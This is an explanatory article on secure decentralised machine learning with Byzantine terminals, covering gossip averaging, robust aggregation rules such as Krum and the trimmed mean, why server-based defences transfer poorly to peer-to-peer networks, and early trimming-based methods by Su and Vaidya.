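# Secure decentralised learning with Byzantine terminals: why few methods exist and how the leading ones work

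## What is secure decentralised learning, and what can a Byzantine terminal do?

Secure decentralised learning is the joint training of one machine-learning model by many devices, such as phones, sensors, hospital computers or robots, that have no central server and cannot all trust each other. Each device, or terminal, keeps its own data and exchanges only models or gradients with the terminals it is directly linked to. The training has to succeed even though some terminals send false models or gradients. Papers also call terminals nodes, agents, workers or clients. "Secure" here refers to the quality of the trained model. Keeping the data secret is a separate problem with its own tools, and *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) treats it separately. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries*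 (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) described the design of secure decentralised algorithms as "at the early stage", though more work has been published since.

### Training with and without a server

A model is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector x with d entries. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a piece of data. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from one random example or a small random batch, takes a small step opposite the estimate, and repeats.

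In server-based learning, the setup used in ordinary federated learning, a server holds the model x. Each round, the server sends x to every terminal, each terminal returns a gradient computed on its own data, and the server averages the gradients to update x. The server is a single point of failure, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, give as a reason for doing without one. They also cite sensor networks, where a device can only reach others a short distance away.

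In decentralised learning each terminal i keeps its own copy xᵢ of the model and exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a graph of links. (The vocabulary in the literature is a mess. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, use "distributed" for the set-up with a server and "decentralized" for the one without; Liu and colleagues call both decentralized and keep "distributed" for the serverless kind.) One round of decentralised SGD goes like this:

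1. Local step. Terminal i computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ at its current model and sets yᵢ = xᵢ − η gᵢ, where η is the step size.
2. Exchange. It sends yᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Gossip average. Its new model is xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ, where the sum runs over the terminal itself and its neighbours.

The weights wᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to one at each terminal. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)) for two neighbours with dᵢ and dⱼ links, and give the remaining weight to the terminal's own model. Two neighbours can compute this weight without a map of the network. If the terminals repeat only step 3, which is plain gossip, a connected network of honest terminals with these weights converges to the exact average of the starting values. With gradient steps in between, even honest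 terminals fall a little short. Liu and colleagues explain that a constant η only brings the terminals near the best model, and that they need a shrinking η to reach it. So some of the error in any experiment is not caused by the attackers.

What should the terminals be minimising? The usual answer is the average loss of the honest ones,

F_H(x) = (1/|H|) Σ Fᵢ(x), summed over i in H,

where Fᵢ is the average loss on terminal i's data and H is the set of honest terminals. Dong and colleagues had written the goal as a sum over all terminals, Byzantine ones included. That is hard to defend, since nobody can check what data a Byzantine terminal holds, or whether it holds any. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason for leaving such terminals out, He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues leave them out as well, and the honest average is again the target in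 *FedSharp* (2026), a method for terminals on a one-way ring. The catch is that the algorithm has to minimise F_H without knowing who belongs to H. It also needs the honest terminals to form a connected graph on their own; otherwise, as *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out, they cannot arrive at a common model at all.

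### The Byzantine threat model

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 puzzle in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors. Yang and colleagues report the main result, that agreement is guaranteed only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot be sure of agreeing if one is a traitor.

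In learning, a Byzantine terminal is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way. In the decentralised version described by He and colleagues, the Byzantine terminals know the data, the algorithm and the current model of every honest terminal. They collude, and each can send a different message along each of its links. Their only limits are that they cannot alter the state of an honest terminal or tamper with a message between two honest terminals. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* also assumes that the adversary knows which terminals the algorithm selects in each round, so selecting them at random does not hide the choice from it. In a weaker model, which Liu and colleagues call "malicious", a faulty terminal may send any message but must send the same one to all its neighbours.

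With a server, the natural measure is f, the assumed maximum number of Byzantine terminals out of n. In a graph, a different measure is needed because Byzantine terminals are free to send different messages to different neighbours. He and colleagues argue that the weight on the links matters there, not the number of Byzantine terminals. One Byzantine terminal with heavy links to everybody can do far more damage than many that reach the honest terminals through a few light links. The second quantity, b, is therefore the largest total weight that any honest terminal gives to its Byzantine neighbours.

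Some milder problems are easy to confuse with Byzantine behaviour. A terminal that crashes works correctly until it stops, then sends nothing. Channel noise garbles honest messages at random, and *FedSharp* models it in addition to Byzantine terminals. In data poisoning, which is closer to Byzantine behaviour, a terminal follows the protocol but trains on data that somebody has corrupted.

Although no real attacker is all-knowing, defending only against data poisoning does not improve the order of the worst-case error in at least one setting. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows this for training with a server, when the loss is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition (roughly, the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, and the constant μ sets how large). Poisoned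 data at f of n terminals forces an error of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ on any first-order method, where ζ² is the heterogeneity, the amount by which the honest terminals' gradients differ. A known Byzantine-robust method achieves the same order against fully Byzantine terminals.

The two threats do differ in their effect on data that the model has not seen. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), which also assumes a server, analyses stability, meaning how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. Stability bounds the gap between the loss in training and the loss on new data. For convex losses, data poisoning worsens stability by order f/(n − f). Byzantine terminals can worsen it by a larger order, √(f/(n − 2f)), once they make up a third of the total. The proof relies on their ability to adapt. They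 watch the traffic and switch to a different vector when a single honest example changes, whereas a poisoner has committed to a dataset before training begins. The full threat model is therefore worth using, at least when many terminals are Byzantine.

### How one false value takes over an average

Suppose four honest terminals report 1, 2, 3 and 6 for one entry of their gradients. The average is 3. If a fifth terminal is Byzantine and reports 100, the average rises to 22.4.

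An attacker who knows the other reports can set the average to any value. The honest numbers add up to 12, so to make the average −50, the fifth terminal sends 5 × (−50) − 12 = −262. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that unequal weights do not prevent this. If the server computes Σ λᵢvᵢ with nonzero weights λᵢ, the last terminal can force any result U by sending U/λₙ minus the sum of the other terms λᵢvᵢ/λₙ. Yang and colleagues remark that this crude attack may be detected, since with many terminals the false vector has to be huge, and they refer to subtler attacks.

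With a server, the damage reaches everyone in one round, while in a graph it spreads one link per round. For example, suppose a ring has five terminals. Four are honest and start with the correct model, 0, and the fifth is Byzantine and sends 90 to both neighbours in every round. Each terminal has two links, so all the weights are 1/3. After one round of plain gossip, the Byzantine terminal's two neighbours hold 30 and the two farther terminals still hold 0. After two rounds they hold 40 and 10, after three about 47 and 20, and after ten about 73 and 63. The values stop changing only when every honest terminal holds 90.

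Gabrielli and Tolomei put the spread in general form, for m Byzantine terminals that each add a fixed offset α to the model they would otherwise send. Let W be the matrix of weights and 1_B the vector with a one for each Byzantine terminal and a zero for each honest one. Then the models drift after T rounds by

α (W + W² + … + Wᵀ) 1_B.

Each power Wᵗ gives how much of one terminal's message has arrived at another after t hops. On a connected graph these powers approach the matrix with 1/n in every entry, so each late round adds about αm/n to every honest model, and the offset accumulates. This calculation covers gossip alone and leaves out the honest gradient steps, which pull the models back. When the two authors planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misclassify) at one terminal of a ring in real training, its effect reached only some hops from that terminal. The position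 of the Byzantine terminals therefore matters in a graph, though not when there is a server.

### The standard aggregation rules

If averaging is the weak point, the obvious fix is to use a different aggregation rule, the formula that combines the incoming vectors v₁, …, vₙ. Researchers developed the standard rules for servers. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same five reports, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 100, with f = 1.

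| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ vᵢ | 22.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | in each coordinate, the middle of the n sorted values | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | in each coordinate, drop the f largest and f smallest values and average the other n − 2f | 3.67 |
| Geometric median | the point v that minimises Σ ‖v − vᵢ‖ | 3 |
| Krum | the vᵢ with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest fellow vectors | 2 |

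The mean is also the point that minimises Σ ‖v − vᵢ‖², and Liu and colleagues trace its fragility to the square, which lets one remote vector dominate the sum. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances without squaring them. It equals the ordinary median for single numbers but usually differs from it when there are more coordinates. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) averages the gradients in groups, then takes the geometric median of the group averages. Dong and colleagues objected that the computation needed for the geometric median grows exponentially with the dimension. That seems too harsh, because although the geometric median has no closed formula in general, Liu and colleagues cite an iterative approximation in which each step takes time proportional to nd.

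The coordinate-wise rules are the simplest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that gradient descent with the trimmed mean has a statistical error of the best possible order, while the median needs weaker assumptions but has an extra error term. Neither is ideal when there are many parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) acknowledges this weakness but recommends both for their speed.

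Krum replaced a simpler rule, which chooses the reported vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding Byzantine terminals can defeat this rule. Suppose the honest reports are again 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the two Byzantine terminals report 600 and 122.4. The 600 pulls the average far from the honest reports, so that the average of all six is exactly 122.4. Because the average always minimises the sum of squared distances, the rule picks the second false report.

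Krum prevents this by ignoring distant vectors when it scores each candidate. With the five reports in the table, each score covers the n − f − 2 = 2 nearest other reports. The report 2 scores 1² + 1² = 2, the reports 1 and 3 score 5 each, 6 scores 25, and 100 scores 18,245, so Krum returns 2, which has the lowest score. The number of neighbours counted varies between papers and can change the result. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, include one more neighbour, which gives 18 for the report 2 and 14 for the report 3, so their Krum returns 3. Their main subject is MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring vectors instead of keeping one. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum, but nobody had proved it robust before this paper.

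A rule is robust if, whichever n − f inputs are taken as the honest ones, the squared distance between its output and their average is at most a fixed multiple κ of their variance. Bareilles and colleagues show that this requires n > 2f and that κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 in the example. The limit exists because the server cannot tell which reports are false. If it receives 1, 2, 3, 6 and 100, the false report could be 1, and 100 could come from an honest terminal with unusual data. The honest average would then be 27.75, and the median, 3, would be off by 24.75. The squared error is 613, which is 0.35 times the honest variance of 1,742. No rule can guarantee a much smaller multiple, and the permitted error grows as the honest terminals' data become more different.

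All of this assumes one server that receives every report. A terminal connected to only a few neighbours, each with its own model, cannot use the same formulas unchanged.

### Consensus and accuracy

Dong and colleagues name two objectives for a secure algorithm, "convergence and optimality". For terminals without a server, clearer terms are consensus, meaning that all honest terminals end with the same model, and accuracy, meaning that the model has a low average loss on the honest terminals' data.

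The ring above reaches consensus and fails on accuracy. Every honest terminal ends at 90, in perfect agreement, and the correct model was 0.

The Byzantine terminal can also send its neighbours different messages. If it sends 90 to one and −90 to the other, plain gossip settles at 54, 18, −18 and −54 around the ring. The average of the four honest models is exactly right, but no two terminals agree and none holds a good model. Conversely, terminals can be accurate without consensus. If everyone's data come from the same source, each terminal could train alone and ignore all messages. Attacks could not affect it, but it would learn nothing from the others. He and colleagues complain that some earlier secure methods came with no evidence that they beat this trivial defence.

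Honest terminals can agree on a wrong answer even when no terminal sends large outliers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three honest terminals hold probability vectors, say (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and a fourth terminal is Byzantine. The honest terminals protect themselves by trimming extreme values in each coordinate separately, and they end up agreeing on (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each entry lies within the range of the honest entries, but the entries add up to 0.3, so the result is not a probability vector and no weighted average of the honest vectors could have produced it.

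## Why have so few secure methods appeared?

The only reason Dong and colleagues gave for the shortage was that the subject was new. They wrote, in a single sentence, that the design of secure decentralised algorithms was at an early stage and few works had investigated it, so they would review "several exemplary works". They then reviewed two such works.

Their comparison table, by contrast, has eight server-based methods. Four are the rules from the previous section: Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The rest are more elaborate:

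- Bulyan first runs Krum to choose a subset of the gradients, then combines that subset coordinate by coordinate. Fewer than a quarter of the terminals may be Byzantine.
- DRACO gives the same data samples to several terminals, so that the server can recover the correct gradient from the redundant copies, much as an error-correcting code repairs a garbled message.
- RSA adds a penalty term to the loss, which restricts each terminal's contribution to a finite set of values.
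- Byzantine SGD tracks the time-average of each terminal's gradients and excludes any terminal whose average varies more than an honest one's should.

Su and Vaidya (2016) proposed one of the two decentralised methods, for networks in which every terminal is linked to every other. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2019) proposed the other, for networks with only some of those links. Both methods train a model that consists of a single number.

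The experiment in the overview does not cover decentralised learning. Dong and colleagues compared four server rules by training a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for 5,000 rounds. Two of the ten terminals were Byzantine, and they either multiplied their gradients by −100 or sent random noise. Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean did about equally well against the reversed gradients, and the geometric median did best against the noise. The experiment could not have included the two decentralised methods, because even this small classifier has 7,840 weights, one for each pairing of 784 pixels with ten digits.

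The count of two was also slightly low. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists ByRDiE, BRIDGE and RD-SVM as earlier attempts. ByRDiE, by Yang and Bajwa, trains a whole parameter vector by updating one entry at a time. It appears to predate the overview, but Dong and colleagues do not cite it. Including it would still have left three methods against eight.

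### Is the field still small?

In 2020, Guo and colleagues repeated the complaint almost word for word, writing that research on Byzantine-resilient decentralised learning was "still at an early stage" and that "very few works" had looked at the threat.

More recent complaints are narrower. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, find a "surprising lack of exploration" of one family of algorithms. These algorithms treat the whole network's task as a single optimisation problem, with the constraint xᵢ = xⱼ on every link, and solve it with a technique such as the alternating direction method of multipliers. Most serverless methods instead train locally and then average with the neighbours. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* objects that existing robust methods generally need a fully connected or at least dense network, so the number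 of messages grows with the square of the number of terminals. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) objects that most methods take the graph as known and begin filtering only after a false neighbour has already got in. These complaints are about the communication demands and assumptions of existing methods, which implies that the field is not empty.

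A proper count of server-based against decentralised defences is hard to find. Li and colleagues tabulate four of each, but only as examples. For *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) screened 2,002 papers and kept 217. Their selection is a doubtful basis for a count because they searched for phrases such as "federated learning backdoor attacks", which would miss a paper on fault-tolerant multi-agent optimisation, Su and Vaidya's name for their subject. They also describe federated learning as run by a central server.

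The sources in this section name eleven secure decentralised methods: RD-SVM, ByRDiE, BRIDGE, UBAR (the method of Guo and colleagues), LID, BALANCE, Basil, Bristle, MoNNA, *FedSharp* and the self-centred clipping of He and colleagues. There are certainly others. The number of server-based methods has grown too. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that alone contains ten robust aggregation rules and four ways of preparing the vectors beforehand. The absolute shortage of 2019 has therefore gone, but server-based methods may well still outnumber decentralised ones.

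### Why a server's rule does not carry over

The main explanation is technical. Suppose a researcher installs the trimmed mean, which has good guarantees when used at a server, on every terminal of a network.

The first difficulty is that a terminal receives fewer messages than a server would. Suppose three of 20 terminals are Byzantine. A server can drop the three largest and three smallest of the 20 values and average the other 14. A terminal with five neighbours has only six values, including its own, so dropping three from each end leaves none. Dropping one from each end instead assumes that at most one neighbour is Byzantine. But all three Byzantine terminals may be its neighbours, in which case 15% of the network sends 60% of the messages it receives. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) gives this as the reason serverless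 training is more exposed to poisoned models. Guo and colleagues add that the number of neighbours varies a great deal between terminals, so an assumption about the whole network may fail locally.

Adding links does not solve every problem, because a Byzantine terminal can send different values to different neighbours, as Dong and colleagues pointed out. If the four honest terminals hold the values from the previous section, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and every terminal is linked to every other, the Byzantine terminal can send 100 to two of the honest terminals and −100 to the other two. Each honest terminal then applies the trimmed mean with f = 1. The terminals that received 100 get 3.67, as the server did in the previous section, and those that received −100 get (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. A server prevents this disagreement because it applies the rule once and sends everyone the same result.

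If the terminals repeat the exchange and the attacker repeats the trick, the gap shrinks to a third of its size in each round, and all four honest terminals approach 2.83 rather than the honest average of 3. If the attacker had sent 100 to everybody, they would have agreed on 3.67 immediately. So the honest terminals on a dense network do reach consensus, but the attacker has some control over the value they agree on. In training, they can't repeat the exchange until the gap closes, because every round brings a new gradient step that can widen it again.

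The gap then affects the gradients. At a server all honest gradients refer to the same model x, so they differ only through the data and the random choice of examples. Without a server, terminal i computes its gradient at xᵢ and terminal j at xⱼ. Liu and colleagues work with the usual smoothness condition, under which moving a model by some distance changes its gradient by at most L times that distance. It follows that

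‖∇Fᵢ(xᵢ) − ∇Fⱼ(xⱼ)‖ ≤ ‖∇Fᵢ(xᵢ) − ∇Fⱼ(xᵢ)‖ + L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The first term on the right comes from differences in the data and would exist even with a server. The second comes from drift between the models. Even the best aggregation rule has an error that grows with the spread of the honest vectors, so drift makes a false vector harder to tell apart from them.

Trimming causes another problem, even without an attacker. Plain gossip with symmetric weights preserves the average of the models, because whatever terminal i gains from its link with terminal j, j loses. Li and colleagues state that this requires every row and every column of the weight matrix to add up to one. Trimming breaks this balance because i may discard j's value while j keeps i's.

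Suppose nine honest terminals form a ring, and three hold 9 while six hold 0, so the average is 3. A server that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest gets 18/7, or about 2.57, which is close. In the ring, each terminal has only its own value and those of its two neighbours, so dropping the highest and lowest leaves the middle value. The result then depends on how the terminals are arranged. If the order is 9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, every terminal has two zeros among its three values, and after one round all of them hold 0. They agree, but the three 9s have had no effect on the result. If the three terminals with 9 are adjacent, each of them has at least two nines among its three values, the others have at least two zeros, and no value ever changes. A ring has too few links for trimming. A denser graph can prevent such a split, but it does not restore the exact average.

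Anybody can check the arithmetic that demonstrates these difficulties. Researchers say the difficulties make secure methods harder to design, and *Giskard* (2026) describes extending the guarantees of robust aggregation to fully decentralised systems as "considerably harder". The claim that they caused the shortage of 2019 is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Guo and colleagues also argue against borrowing a server's defence because many of those defences are not very good. Rules that compare distances accept a harmful vector if it lies close to the honest ones. Rules that test each gradient on fresh data need a dataset that the server usually lacks. A terminal that adopts one of these rules also takes on its weakness. Guo and colleagues report that ByRDiE and BRIDGE, which both rely on trimming, fail against sophisticated attacks. Their comparison calls for some caution because they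 were presenting a competing method, but the general point does not depend on it.

### Agreeing first, then aggregating

Distributed computing has had a solution to much of this problem for decades. If honest terminals go wrong because they work from different lists of vectors, they can first agree on one list, which is called interactive consistency. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend its results from a server to a peer-to-peer network. Once the honest terminals agree on the list, each applies the same deterministic rule to it, so they all get the same output.

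"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) gives a simple protocol for tolerating one Byzantine terminal. Let A, B and C be honest and D Byzantine.

1. Every terminal sends its vector to all the others.
2. Every terminal forwards each vector it has received to the remaining terminals.
3. Each terminal now has three versions of every other terminal's vector, one direct and two forwarded, and it keeps the version that occurs most often.

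When the sender is honest, this works because D can falsify only one of the three versions. If D is the sender and sends 100 to A and B but −100 to C, all three honest terminals hold 100, 100 and −100 after the forwarding, so they all record 100. If D sends three different values, no value has a majority, but the honest terminals still hold the same three values, so they all record a default such as 0. D can still send a false gradient, but it can't make the honest terminals record different values for it.

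Agreement greatly increases traffic. An ordinary exchange among n fully connected terminals takes n(n − 1) vectors. Forwarding raises this to n(n − 1)², which is 36 instead of 12 for four terminals, and 810 instead of 90 for ten. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, ten terminals would send 3.2 gigabytes in every training round instead of 0.36. This protects against only one Byzantine terminal. To tolerate f of them, the simple protocol needs f + 1 rounds of messages, and each extra round multiplies the traffic by roughly n. Some agreement protocols send less, so these figures don't apply to all of them. But every terminal must still obtain every other terminal's vector, and *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* considers even quadratic traffic a bottleneck.

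Cambus and colleagues also assume synchronous rounds, a fully connected network and fewer than n/3 Byzantine terminals, whereas a server can in principle tolerate any number below n/2. Sensors that reach only their nearest neighbours do not form a fully connected network.

Agreement also doesn't remove the false vectors from the list. It reduces the serverless problem to the server problem, so the server's limits still apply. Cambus and colleagues measure those limits. With n vectors of which up to t may be false, they compute the average of every subset of n − t vectors. At least one of these averages contains only honest vectors, but nobody knows which. They draw the smallest ball that contains all the averages, then judge a rule by the distance between its output and the true average of the honest vectors, divided by the ball's radius.

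For the reports 1, 2, 3, 6 and 100 with t = 1, the five possible averages are 27.75, 27.5, 27.25, 26.5 and 3, so the ball is the interval from 3 to 27.75, with radius 12.375. The paper compares three rules. One returns the centre of the ball. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) finds the n − t vectors that lie closest together and averages them. The Box algorithm trims each coordinate, intersects the remaining region with the smallest box around the possible averages, and returns the centre of the overlap.

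| Rule | Output | Error if 100 is the false report | Error if 1 is the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the ball | 15.375 | 12.375 | 12.375 |
| MDA | 3 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Box | 4.5 | 1.5 | 23.25 |

The centre of the ball has the best guarantee, a ratio of 1, but it is a very poor rule because a false report can move its output a long way. If the false report were a million instead of 100, the output would be about 125,000. Cambus and colleagues acknowledge that a good ratio does not give good results in their experiments, because of Byzantine outliers. MDA can be off by twice the radius, as it is in the last column, but it discards the false report.

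They therefore also require validity, a guarantee about where the output can lie. If every coordinate of the output must stay within the range of the honest values, the Box algorithm achieves a ratio of at most 2√min(n, d) for n terminals and d parameters. No rule can guarantee a ratio below √(½ min(⌊(n − t)/t⌋, d)) when t of the terminals are Byzantine. For a large model with ten terminals, one of them Byzantine, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 2.1 and 6.3. A stricter condition, that the output be a weighted average of honest vectors, requires more than (d + 1)t terminals, which rules it out for any model of realistic size.

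The reply is therefore correct for a small, well-connected network, where a designer who can accept the message load can reuse a server's rule and keep its guarantee. It does not help with the sparse networks that motivate much of decentralised learning. Even Cambus and colleagues ran their experiments in the server setting, with ten clients on MNIST.

### Servers, software and attacks

A more mundane explanation is that most people who worked on secure training studied systems with a server, as federated learning normally has one. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of defences, places robust aggregation at the server, and Li and colleagues note that most studies of active attacks assume a trusted server and malicious clients. These sources document the convention, but its effect on the number of decentralised defences is an inference. Habit would explain why few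 researchers looked at the serverless case, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because security work also lagged behind the growing trend towards serverless training that Guo and colleagues describe.

Software follows the same convention. ByzFL has a Client class for honest terminals, a ByzantineClient class for attackers and a Server class that aggregates the updates and broadcasts the result. A researcher describes an experiment in one configuration file, and the library runs every chosen attack against every chosen rule. It records the best test accuracy the model reached during training under each attack and reports the lowest, so a rule cannot score well by resisting only the attack its designers had in mind. Testing a new server rule this way takes a few lines of code, but testing a new gossip rule would require adding a graph, a separate model for each terminal and a separate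 message for each link.

The available tools no doubt contribute to the shortage of decentralised methods, but they do not explain why so few existed in 2019. ByzFL, which simulates a server, appeared only in 2025, too late to have favoured server-based methods in 2019. González and colleagues write that the general frameworks for federated learning, such as Flower and TensorFlow Federated, do not natively simulate Byzantine attacks, and that most published results come from custom code. Researchers working with a server therefore had to write their own simulations too, and they still produced eight methods. ByzFL's rules and attacks also work on plain arrays of numbers, without the simulated server, so a decentralised project can reuse them. The library itself draws on decentralised work, since one of its rules, MoNNA, comes from a 2023 work that *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*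 lists among the peer-to-peer methods.

A lack of attacks may have kept the subject small. Researchers often build a defence because somebody has published an attack, and the standard attacks assume a server. In A Little Is Enough, for example, the Byzantine terminals compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest gradients in each coordinate and send μ − εσ, with ε small enough for the result to pass as honest. This is straightforward when all the gradients go to one place. In a network, each honest terminal compares the false vector with those from a different set of neighbours, so the same ε may go unnoticed at one terminal and stand out at another.

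However, there is little evidence that attacks on peer-to-peer networks were scarce, and scarcity can at best be inferred for the earliest years. Guo and colleagues derived an attack in the same paper as their defence. Suppose the honest terminals use plain averaging, and a Byzantine terminal wants to shift the model of a terminal several links away by a vector v. Each terminal on the path divides what it receives by its number of neighbours plus one, so the attacker multiplies v by all of these numbers in advance. In the ring of the previous section each factor is 3, which is why the false 90 had shifted the two farther terminals by 90/(3 × 3) = 10 after two rounds. Gabrielli and Tolomei cite several more attacks on serverless training, including backdoors in peer-to-peer federated learning and a 2023 attack designed to give the attacker a competitive advantage.

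Another possible reason, also inferred, this time from the reference list of the 2019 overview, is that work on training without a trusted centre began in other fields and for simpler models, before the machine-learning community took up the Byzantine problem. Six of the seven papers behind the eight server-based methods appeared at conferences on machine learning or artificial intelligence, all within about two years. Su and Vaidya published at a conference on distributed computing, a year before Krum, and Sundaram and Gharesifard published in a journal of automatic control. Dong and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first comprehensive overview of both kinds of network, named high-dimensional models as a direction for future research.

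## How did the first two methods work?

Both decentralised methods that Dong and colleagues reviewed rely on trimming. The model is a single number x, so the gradient of terminal i's loss Fᵢ(x) is a single slope. The losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), so the slope never falls as x grows, and any point with zero slope is a minimum. For example, (x − a)² is lowest at a, and the average of several such losses is lowest at the average of their values of a.

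### Why nobody can minimise the honest average exactly

*Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) starts by proving that no method can always minimise the total loss of the honest terminals. Suppose four terminals claim the losses (x + 1)², x², x² and (x − 1)², and one of them is Byzantine. If the fourth terminal is Byzantine, the honest minimisers are −1, 0 and 0, and the correct answer is −1/3. If the first terminal is Byzantine, the correct answer is 1/3. The second and third terminals receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one case.

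Sending more messages or adding digital signatures would not help, because the Byzantine terminal follows the protocol and falsifies only its data. The argument therefore also applies to data poisoning.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove something harsher. If an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when every terminal is honest, a single Byzantine terminal can make it return any value and remain undetected. Suppose three honest terminals have minimisers 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker wants the answer 50. It pretends to have the loss (x − 194)², and the exact minimiser of the four losses is (1 + 2 + 3 + 194)/4 = 50. Since an honest terminal could have had that loss, the algorithm has to accept it. A secure method must therefore give a slightly wrong answer in some cases where nobody is attacking. (The theorem assumes that the losses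 can be almost any convex functions. If all honest terminals had the same minimiser, each could find it alone.)

Su and Vaidya therefore settle for a weaker goal. The honest terminals should agree on a minimiser of

Σ αᵢFᵢ(x), summed over i in H,

where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. Equal weights would give the honest average back. Without further conditions the goal is too easy, since one honest terminal could have all the weight, so Su and Vaidya also ask how many honest terminals can be sure of a weight above zero. The answer is at most |H| − f, where |H| is the number of honest terminals.

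For example, suppose four terminals claim the minimisers 1, 2, 2 and 4, and f = 1. If the last terminal is Byzantine, the answer must lie between 1 and 2, and if the first is Byzantine, it must lie between 2 and 4. The terminals in the middle can't determine which case holds, so they have to output 2, the only value in both ranges. Suppose the last terminal is in fact the Byzantine one. The first terminal's loss has a positive slope at 2 and the other two honest losses have zero slope there, so 2 minimises the weighted sum only if the first terminal's weight is zero, which means that an honest terminal with unusual data has no influence on the answer.

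### Su and Vaidya's method for a full network

Their 2015 report begins with an algorithm they call "not necessarily practical". Each terminal sends a complete description of its loss to all the others through a Byzantine broadcast, a protocol that gives every honest terminal the same copy. The honest terminals agree on the losses first, and aggregate them afterwards by solving the same trimmed equation. For a real dataset, the description of a loss could be as large as the data.

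Su and Vaidya (2018), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, give a much lighter algorithm, in which each terminal sends one message per round to every other terminal. Round t goes like this for terminal j:

1. It computes the gradient of its own loss at its current model xⱼ and sends both numbers, model and gradient, to everyone. If a terminal sends it nothing, it fills in a default pair.
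2. It sorts the n models, including its own, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the other n − 2f.
3. It sorts the n gradients separately, drops the f largest and f smallest, and takes the midpoint g̃ⱼ between the largest and the smallest of those left.
4. Its new model is the average from step 2 minus ηₜg̃ⱼ, where ηₜ is the step size.

Because the two lists are separate, terminal j may discard another terminal's model and keep its gradient, or the reverse.

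This example starts with step 2 alone. Honest terminals A, B and C hold the values 1, 2 and 3, and f = 1. Byzantine terminal D sends −100 to A and 100 to B and C in every round. A sorts −100, 1, 2, 3 and averages 1 and 2. B and C sort 1, 2, 3, 100 and average 2 and 3.

| Round | A | B | C | Gap between honest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
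| 3 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.375 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 |

The gap halves each time, and with four terminals D can't slow this down. At most, it can make one honest terminal average the lower two honest models while another averages the upper two, and those averages are half the old gap apart. As in the earlier example with five terminals, D can influence where the honest models meet, which here is 2.5 instead of 2.

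Gradient steps can widen the gap again, so Su and Vaidya assume that no honest gradient exceeds some bound L in size, and they shrink the step size ηₜ over time. The midpoint g̃ⱼ also stays within L, so in the example the new gap is at most half the old one plus 2ηₜL. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as ηₜ does. If the steps shrank too fast, the terminals would stop before reaching a good model. Su and Vaidya require the sum of all ηₜ to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite, which ηₜ = 1/t satisfies.

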